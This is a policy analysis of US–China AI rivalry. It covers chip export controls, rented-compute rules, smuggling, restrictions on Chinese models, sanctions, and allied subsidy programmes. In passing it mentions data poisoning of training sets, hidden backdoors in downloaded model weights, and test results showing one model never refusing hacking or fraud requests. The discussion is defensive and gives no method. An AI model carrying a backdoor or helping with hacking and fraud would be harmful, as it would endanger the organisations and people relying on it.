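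Some of these rules would do little against the attacks described earlier. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee tells developers to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. That may remove pornography and banned political material, but it wouldn't stop data poisoning, which has worked in experiments with a far smaller share of the training text.

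The government has recently paid more attention to keeping technology and people in the country. According to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), Bloomberg reported in May that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed permission to travel abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children now needed it too, even for short trips. The permission requirement isn't a complete travel ban, and it's unclear how many families it affects.

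The published law looks narrower than the reported practice. Travel rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security", as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. But 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令*, explains that this clause covers citizens who have broken export-control or technology-trade rules. The reports that even engineers who have broken no rule need permission to holiday abroad rely on anonymous sources.

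In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). One anonymous source said officials had also raised the idea of making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. The idea is known only from that account, although it is sometimes described as a law against AI theft. China's criminal code already covers much of the same conduct. Since 2021, it has punished stealing trade secrets for foreign organisations, with more than five years in prison in serious cases.

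After the talks, on 16 October, the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, with public comments open until 15 November. Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and that access through APIs, apps and websites would not count as an export, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

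According to *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (荣, 2026), the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 are both over the size limit, but only ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted, because Kimi K3's weights are already public.

The draft does not make clear whether the next Kimi model would need a licence before release. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promises simplified licences for open-source exports, which suggests that a company might need a licence before publishing a new model above the thresholds. Beijing would then be able to formally review such models before release while still supporting openness. In May, a meeting of Chinese legal experts had proposed a stricter approach, under which the most sensitive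 frontier models could be kept from public release altogether.

Officials describe all this as routine. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the ministry's position that the revision isn't aimed at any country. 荣 sees a new phase in which "technological sovereignty" comes first, and connects it to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planner ordered the companies to undo the deal, and in August Manus said it was independent again. The order is hard to see as routine because it applied to a company that had already moved its headquarters and core staff abroad.

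### How different is the United States?

Much of the difference between China and the United States is one of degree. The US government also has national plans and programmes for AI, such as the Genesis Mission. It funds chip factories and buys from leading developers, and in 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Luong thinks China does far more to spread AI through ordinary industry, while American policy has concentrated on frontier research.

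The two governments also borrow from each other. China's commerce ministry says it looked at international practice when it drafted its controls, and their 10²⁶ threshold is the same as California's. The American government went further in one respect when its June letter to Anthropic treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export, which the Chinese draft expressly does not do.

The United States differs in kind from China in what a company or an employee can do about a government decision. Anthropic publicly disputed the June letter, one of its customers sued, and Anthropic is still fighting the Department of Defense in court. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai didn't answer Reuters' questions about their meetings with officials. No American rule requires the families of private AI executives to ask permission before going on holiday. The contrast has limits. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the US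 government's request without any public order it could have challenged, and the White House keeps its vetting procedure secret.

The American and Chinese governments can both block or undo a foreign takeover on security grounds. American courts cannot overturn the president's final decision, but in 2014 an appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond. China's Foreign Investment Law states that security review decisions, such as the one on Manus, are final.

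## Do chip controls and restrictions on Chinese models work?

American chip controls have probably slowed China's AI developers but haven't stopped them. One of China's largest AI data centres has less than a tenth of the computing power of the largest American one, yet the best Chinese models come out only months after their American counterparts. Governments can keep Chinese models out of their own systems, but they can't recall files people have already downloaded.

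### Why governments control chips

Chips are easier for a government to control than anything else an AI developer needs. Data and training methods can be sent abroad over the internet, but chips are physical goods, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

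The time a training run takes is roughly

days = C / (N × s × 86,400)

where C is the number of operations the training needs, N the number of chips, s the useful operations each chip performs per second, and 86,400 the number of seconds in a day. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if it runs at 40% of its peak speed. To train a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 of these chips would need almost eight years and 100,000 would need about a month.

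A shortage of chips also limits how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve. But a developer with few chips can wait longer, find more efficient methods or use somebody else's chips, so controls are better at delaying a model than at preventing it.

### Four years of changing rules

The first broad controls, in October 2022, blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The rule covered chips that were very fast and could exchange data with other chips quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that officials relied too much on the speed of connections between chips and underestimated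 what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limits a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker chip, for Chinese customers. In December 2024 the department restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes.

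The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip sales to China. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened controls further by letting officials judge each application to sell China the H200 separately, instead of presuming they would refuse it. By the Commerce Department's measure, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20.

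| What a Chinese developer might want | American rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's most advanced chips | No sales |
| The H200, its equivalents and weaker AI chips | Commerce decides case by case |
| The fastest memory and advanced chipmaking machines | Exporters need a licence, which Commerce normally refuses |
| Large amounts of rented computing outside the United States | Chip suppliers need a licence, since 19 November |
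| Rented computing inside the United States | No general licence requirement |

Congress may limit the administration's freedom to approve chip sales. In 2025 it dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying scarce chips, from the annual defence bill after reported opposition from the White House (WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for several bills that would restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Committee members want these bills included in this year's defence bill.

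### The November rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent thousands of them in another country. Under the Commerce Department's old advice, using software or rented computing power remotely did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud rental as "a path of least resistance" around the controls.

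The interim rule that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It controls the chips themselves rather than classifying renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies if the data centre's customers are companies from Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or have an ultimate parent based in any of these places (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

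"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so 12 million units equal roughly 760 H100s. By the formula above, 760 chips would need more than ten years to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. The limit therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power for ordinary business but not enough to train a frontier model at one site.

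A developer might try to rent 700 chips from each of several data centres. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one, but it apparently doesn't add up the capacity of separate sites. Separate sites are of little use for training one large model, but a Chinese company could still use them to serve customers abroad, leaving its chips at home free for research.

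Data centres have several new duties:

- Those that serve companies in the embargoed countries must identify the end users, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.
- They must also check whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).
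- Those that already provide Chinese companies with more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule exempts the systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media.

The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials see a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs. The licence requirement may reduce smuggling, but the exemption gives American firms a commercial advantage over companies in friendly countries.

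The Remote Access Security Act would be a more direct solution, because it would let Commerce regulate remote access itself. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The act matters most for data centres inside the United States, which the November rule appears not to cover because their chips are never exported. The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure used by people and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*), so it would do little to settle whether Commerce could again stop a Canadian programmer from using an American model.

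John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that BIS had always written its own rules before.

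### Smuggling

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a third country, give a false destination and ship them on to China. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

In a much larger case, still under investigation, American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would buy about 300,000 chips, compared with 4,000 in the Texas case. Nobody has shown how many of Megaspeed's chips reached China, if any. The company also rented computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal at the time.

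The investigation has been slow. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. Tang reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips left the country.

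One Senate bill would have the Commerce Department track AI chips after they are sold. For example, a nearby server could send a chip a signed request and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip had not been moved to Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres away. The check would not reveal who was using the chip, so a tracking law would help against smuggling but not against rental.

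### How far behind is China?

The best public comparison of computing power is the research group Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026). It uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

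Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 5.5% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American site, which had the equivalent of 1,475,000 on 27 November, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. If every chip worked on one model, Horinger could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 36 days and Colossus 2 in about two. So a site with 5.5% of the leader's capacity can still train a very large model, but it can train far fewer of them in a year.

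The gap between models is much smaller than one would expect from these figures. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a developer with 7% of a rival's computing power would need almost four halvings, or about 31 months, to catch up through better methods alone. But the leading Chinese open-weight model in early December was about three months behind on Raschka's measure, and the British government's testers found a lag of four to seven months in hacking skill in mid-2026.

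Comparing the two sites overstates the difference in computing power each developer has for training, because SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and two other companies. Chinese developers also use other sites at home, rented capacity abroad and probably some smuggled chips. They learn from published research and, in some cases, from distilling American models. Each of these probably narrows the gap between models, but nobody has measured by how much.

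Chinese technology executives disagree about how much the controls hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders played down their chances of overtaking the United States (eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). But a Huawei executive has said that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the restrictions (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). Both claims may be self-interested, since Huawei sells alternatives to the restricted chips and developers who want more chips benefit from stressing the shortage.

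The controls have therefore probably delayed Chinese developers and raised their expenses, but it's unclear whether Chinese models would otherwise be level with American ones or only slightly closer. The delay may shrink if Commerce approves the sale of many H200 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in one year would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. That many chips would have about twice the capacity of Colossus 2. The delay may instead grow because the November rule also restricts rented chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the new restrictions and American developers' efforts against distillation are hitting Chinese companies at the same time.

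Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that controls buy time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. That seems right, but a delay of a few months can still be valuable, for example if defenders use it to fix software before attackers get an equally capable model.

### Have the controls helped Huawei?

Critics argue that chip controls create a protected market for Chinese chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the income on better chips. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

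China began pushing for its own chips long before the controls. The government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and officials have since pressed buyers to choose Chinese chips even when Nvidia's were available. The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

Controls on chips increase demand for Chinese substitutes, but more customers don't help Huawei much if it can't make enough chips. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory therefore matter as much as controls on chips, because they limit how many substitutes China can produce. In 2023, Huawei surprised Washington with a phone processor more advanced than the controls were meant to allow. But *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips Huawei makes have roughly a 25th of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

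Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a problem for Huawei. It forecasts that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it also expects Nvidia's computing per gigabyte to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period. Together, these differences would give Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's computing output in 2028. The forecast depends on factories that don't exist yet, so that figure could be badly wrong, but even a 25-fold gap would be large.

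Chinese chips are already good enough for some work. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because a chip that fails during training can interrupt a job involving thousands of others. DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei's chips in 2025 and went back to Nvidia's. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips are also beginning to power some training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

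Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. But if the controls make thousands of engineers use Huawei's tools every day, the tools will probably improve. This could be the most lasting drawback of the controls, since Chinese developers would still have better tools and know how to use them even if Washington lifted every restriction.

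### Keeping Chinese models out of government

American restrictions on the use of Chinese models are newer and much narrower. Section 1532 of the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to remove Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean AI from its systems, and names DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer. According to WilmerHale, the ban also covers contractors, and the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and counter-terrorism. Another section tells intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from national security systems.

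These bans are easy to justify. The Pentagon is a likely target for a hidden backdoor, can afford other models, and doesn't have to prove that a supplier is malicious before choosing another. Australia and Taiwan took a similar step in early 2025 by banning DeepSeek from government devices, mainly because its app sends data to China. Running downloaded weights on a government server avoids that problem but not the risk of a backdoor.

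Enforcing the ban is harder when the model is part of another product. A defence contractor might buy a coding agent like the one Cursor built using Kimi and not know which model it was based on. The Pentagon could require suppliers to declare the origin of every model in their products, but it would have to check some of the declarations.

Just Security published a proposal in August 2026 to test Chinese models instead of banning them or ignoring the risks. Government testers would gather evidence that agencies and companies could use to manage those risks. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, has published five such reports since January 2025. In its tests, one DeepSeek model never refused to help with hacking or online fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly every time. These results are a reason to worry about criminals using the model, but a company that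 uses it to sort invoices would learn little from them about its own risk and would find tests for backdoors and insecure code more useful.

### Why a wider ban would be hard to enforce

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would be harder to enforce than a ban on selling Chinese cars, which works because a car has to pass through a port. A model is a file, and thousands of people may have copies before a law takes effect. They can share it privately, download it again from a foreign website, rename it, retrain it or merge it with another model. Just Security counts more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Investigators can sometimes identify a derivative by comparing its weights with the original's, but only if they can obtain the weights.

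The government could still reach most large users by ordering American hosting companies to stop offering the models and American platforms to remove the files. This would work best for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because few people own the servers needed to run them. Banks and public companies would obey the ban, but criminals would not, and it would do almost nothing about small models that run on a laptop.

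A president might also struggle to impose the ban without Congress. The main law on economic emergencies exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress later passed a separate law against the app, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. A law that banned a model's weights would raise a different free-speech question, because courts have treated some computer code as speech.

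Brookings objects that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice and innovation at home while Chinese companies gained ground everywhere else. It also argues that supporters of restrictions offer little or no evidence of a threat to national security.

The comparison with cars has limits. If Chinese models disappeared from the American market, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another and have good reason to innovate. And Just Security's August essay argues that Chinese models are displacing American developers of open models, who might therefore benefit from restrictions. But Brookings is right that customers would pay more. If a Chinese model does a company's work for 30% of the price of a closed one, losing it could more than triple the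 company's bill. CAISI's reports are better evidence than Brookings allows, though they don't show a danger serious enough to justify banning every use.

### Sanctions and trade remedies

The Entity List limits exports to listed companies but doesn't stop Americans from downloading their models. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. Nineteen months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open models for hacking. The listing may have made GLM-5.3 slower or more expensive to develop, but it didn't keep Z.ai from being a leading developer of open models.

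Listed companies can also buy through subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended that change until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

*China's AI Heist*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs* from May 2026, argues for trade remedies, which penalise products instead of cutting off supplies. Under section 337 of the Tariff Act, the US International Trade Commission can exclude imports that rely on unfair practices, including the theft of trade secrets. But in 2015 a federal appeals court held that this power covers physical goods and not data sent over the internet. The commission could perhaps exclude a Chinese robot that runs on a copied model, but not the model itself. Anti-dumping duties, which penalise goods sold at unfairly low prices, have the same limitation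 and would also be hard to collect on a free download.

Trade remedies could still be useful against Chinese companies that sell hardware in America, because those companies could lose sales there. They would put much less pressure on a model developer with few American sales. The government would also have to prove that a particular model depended on stolen technology, which is difficult because the public evidence on distillation is disputed.

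### Chinese countermeasures

China has answered chip controls mainly by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced a new round of controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in some chips and optical equipment. In October 2025, after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, China announced much broader controls on rare earths, which go into magnets for cars, weapons and machinery. In a truce that followed, China suspended the October controls for a year and Washington suspended the rule on subsidiaries.

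China has also restricted American suppliers. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker, on security grounds, and it later told state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips. It has less opportunity to retaliate against American models, since Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China.

The rare-earth controls are the most effective of these measures because they made Washington give something up. They may also have made it more cautious about enforcing its own rules, if Trump's account of the Megaspeed delay is accurate. Threats like this can limit what even well-designed export controls achieve.

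### How to tell whether each measure works

| Measure | Result that would show it works | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip sales | New Chinese models take longer to match American ones as the gap in computing grows | The delay stays the same or shrinks |
| Controls on memory and chipmaking machines | Huawei keeps missing its own production targets | Huawei meets them with Chinese-made parts |
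| The November rule | Chinese developers lose rented capacity and release large models later | They move to many small sites or to data centres using Chinese chips |
| Action against smuggling | Black-market chip prices in China rise well above normal prices | Prices stay close to normal despite more arrests |
| Section 1532 | Random checks of contractors' software find no banned models | Checks find renamed or hidden copies |
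| A wider ban | Users switch to comparable American models and suffer fewer security failures | They use hidden copies or pay more for no gain in security |
| Entity List sanctions | Listed developers fall behind similar unlisted ones | Both progress at the same speed |
| Trade remedies | Hardware makers stop using copied models to keep American customers | They give up the American market or conceal the model's origin |

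Some of this evidence may already exist. The Commerce Department will receive monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned data centres in the five countries. It will also receive licence applications that show how much computing Chinese companies rent elsewhere. If it published the totals, outsiders could compare them with the timing and quality of new Chinese models without learning any company's secrets.

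## Do subsidies, export promotion and alliances strengthen democratic economies?

So far these programmes have produced more plans than computers or sales. The American export programme named its first packages in November 2026, and the European Union has not yet chosen a site for its AI "gigafactories". Smaller programmes in Britain and India already provide working computers to researchers and companies. Losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June gave America's allies a strong reason to depend less on American AI, but there is little evidence that it changed what they bought.

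### What the money is meant to do

A government that promises to buy computing time for several years gives a data-centre builder a steady income to borrow against, so the builder can work on a larger scale than private customers alone would support. Governments also want to set standards. If ministries abroad write their security rules around American products, American suppliers can sell there without redesigning anything, while their competitors have to adapt.

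A country can also use exports to make other countries depend on it, which earns it money and lets it threaten to cut off their supply. To escape that threat, those countries may pay extra for a supplier of their own.

| Programme | Began | Public money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | July 2025 | No grants; help with licences and federal financing | First 33 packages named in November 2026 |
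| American grant for open models | August 2025 | $75 million, plus $77 million from Nvidia | Pays for open models at the Allen Institute for AI |
| EU AI gigafactories | July 2026 (tender) | Up to €10 billion | No site chosen |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit and Isambard-AI supercomputer | 2025 | Up to £500 million and £225 million | Isambard-AI opened in July 2025 |
| Japan's chip and AI plan | November 2024 | Over 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) by fiscal 2030 | Rapidus, a new chipmaker, made test transistors in July 2025 and plans mass production in 2027 |
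| South Korea's national model project | August 2025 | About 530 billion won ($350 million) | Five teams built models; the government dropped two in January 2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | 104 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years | Over 38,000 chips to rent at subsidised prices; the start-up Sarvam AI unveiled two models in February 2026 |

### The American menu

The American AI Exports Program promotes complete packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications. These packages cannot include Chinese companies or technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that groups of companies submitted 78 applications by the June deadline.

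American diplomats will offer foreign buyers the chosen packages from a "menu", as officials call it. A chosen group gets priority in talks between governments, faster export-licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the full package.

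The menu is less than three weeks old, so it has no sales record yet. The main worry is that it will help companies make sales they would have made anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration not to let it become a way of "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

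The selection rules partly address this. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* notes that a proposal has a stronger case if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a "country of concern", such as China. Commerce could show whether the rule works by publishing which competitor lost each sale.

In November the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the largest recent deal, an agreement with Qatar to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The deal benefits American chipmakers, but because Qatar is a monarchy, it does more for American sales than for democratic economies as a group.

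### American support for open models

Washington's support for open models is less consistent. Its 2025 AI action plan, like China's plan, called for developing them, which Daniels and Dohmen describe as a shift away from closed models. But the White House's national security technology strategy of August 2026 lists 15 critical areas and 12 subfields of AI without mentioning open weights, though it includes brain-computer interfaces and digital assets. Patrick Tucker of Nextgov called the omission a huge oversight, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*.

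The omission may mean little, because the strategy describes its subfields as illustrative and promises more detailed plans for each technology. The budget is a better guide to priorities. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute $152 million, while OpenAI's adjusted losses averaged about $118 million a day in the third quarter.

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU wants up to seven very large computing sites that start-ups, universities and public bodies can use. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts public funding at up to €10 billion, which officials hope will attract at least €20 billion from private investors. According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU would pay up to €500 million for each of four sites and up to €1 billion for each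 of three larger ones. That comes to €5 billion at most, so national governments would have to provide the rest of the public funding.

The timetable for the AI gigafactories has slipped. Officials had planned the tender for "February 2026 or later" and opened it on 30 July. Bids were due on 12 November, but a week before that date EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) announced an extension. It now lists deadlines of 3 December and 4 February 2027. Construction was supposed to start in 2027.

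The sums are small beside private spending. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity at the Colossus site in Tennessee (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). The EU's €10 billion would cover that rent for about nine months.

Existing public machines are smaller still. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. If each performs like an H100, training a model at California's 10²⁶-operation threshold would occupy the whole machine for about a year and a half. It is useful for research, safety testing and smaller models, but too small to compete with OpenAI.

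### Where allies' aims conflict

American and European officials have incompatible goals, because Europe becomes more dependent on American technology as the US export programme wins customers there. William Kimmitt, who runs trade promotion at the Commerce Department, wants the world's next AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values", the International Trade Administration reports. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, says Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for technologies that keep hospitals and power grids running.

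In practice, Europe has compromised. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería. Europeans would own the buildings and decide who uses them, but would still need American chips.

The Commission's plans for public purchasing are a compromise too. On 3 June it proposed a package of laws and investments worth an estimated €422 billion over a decade, without settling who would pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. Mistral's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in a stricter version, has said public purchasing could decide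 whether European technology survives.

American policy also both encourages and restricts exports. The export programme promises buyers faster licences, while November's chip rule requires new ones for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Governments in the region might reasonably wonder whether Washington wants to sell to them or suspects them of evasion.

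### What changed after June?

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to everyone, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan. Politicians responded within hours. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said others could "unplug" infrastructure that France did not control. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Rennolds, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals had lost a model they were piloting. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so any such pilot had barely begun.

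Budget changes caused by the suspension are harder to find. The Commission's package came out nine days before it, and officials had been planning the gigafactories since 2025, so the suspension created neither, though it may have made both easier to pass. Electron Libre's *Fable 5* argues that Europe has plenty of strategies and plans but lacks technological results.

Companies mostly tried to spread their risk. Siemens uses Chinese, American and European models, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Experts interviewed for that article say most European firms still choose models based on performance and price. In Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud said European open models are "not impressive", which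 leaves mainly Chinese ones.

A company might prefer a backup to a domestic supplier if the backup costs much less. Suppose a domestic model costs $3 million a year more than an American one, and the company sees a 5% chance each year of a damaging cut-off from the American model. Switching pays only if a cut-off would cost more than $60 million. Keeping an open model on standby for $300,000 a year pays if a cut-off would cost more than $6 million.

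Usage figures don't isolate the effect of the suspension. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many different models, fell from 55% in January to 33% by June. Much of that fall probably came before 12 June. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* links growing use of Chinese models to both the controls and rising fees. Anthropic's total revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, so customers did not leave in large numbers.

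A second suspension could be worse for foreigners. During the first, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer (2026). If the company can tell which customers are foreign, it could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, and the US government would get fewer complaints at home.

### Canada's choice

Canada is a close American ally with respected AI researchers but no frontier model. Its best-known developer, Cohere, sells models to businesses and has merged with Germany's Aleph Alpha. In December 2024 the Canadian government announced a plan to spend up to C$2 billion on computing. Canadian programmers at Legion, the company that sued over the June order, were among those who lost access.

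Canada could keep buying the best American models and accept the risk. Shamir thinks the short-term harm to Europe from losing Fable was modest, because other models could do most of the same work, and the same is probably true of Canada. The exception is cyber defence, where a somewhat weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker's model finds.

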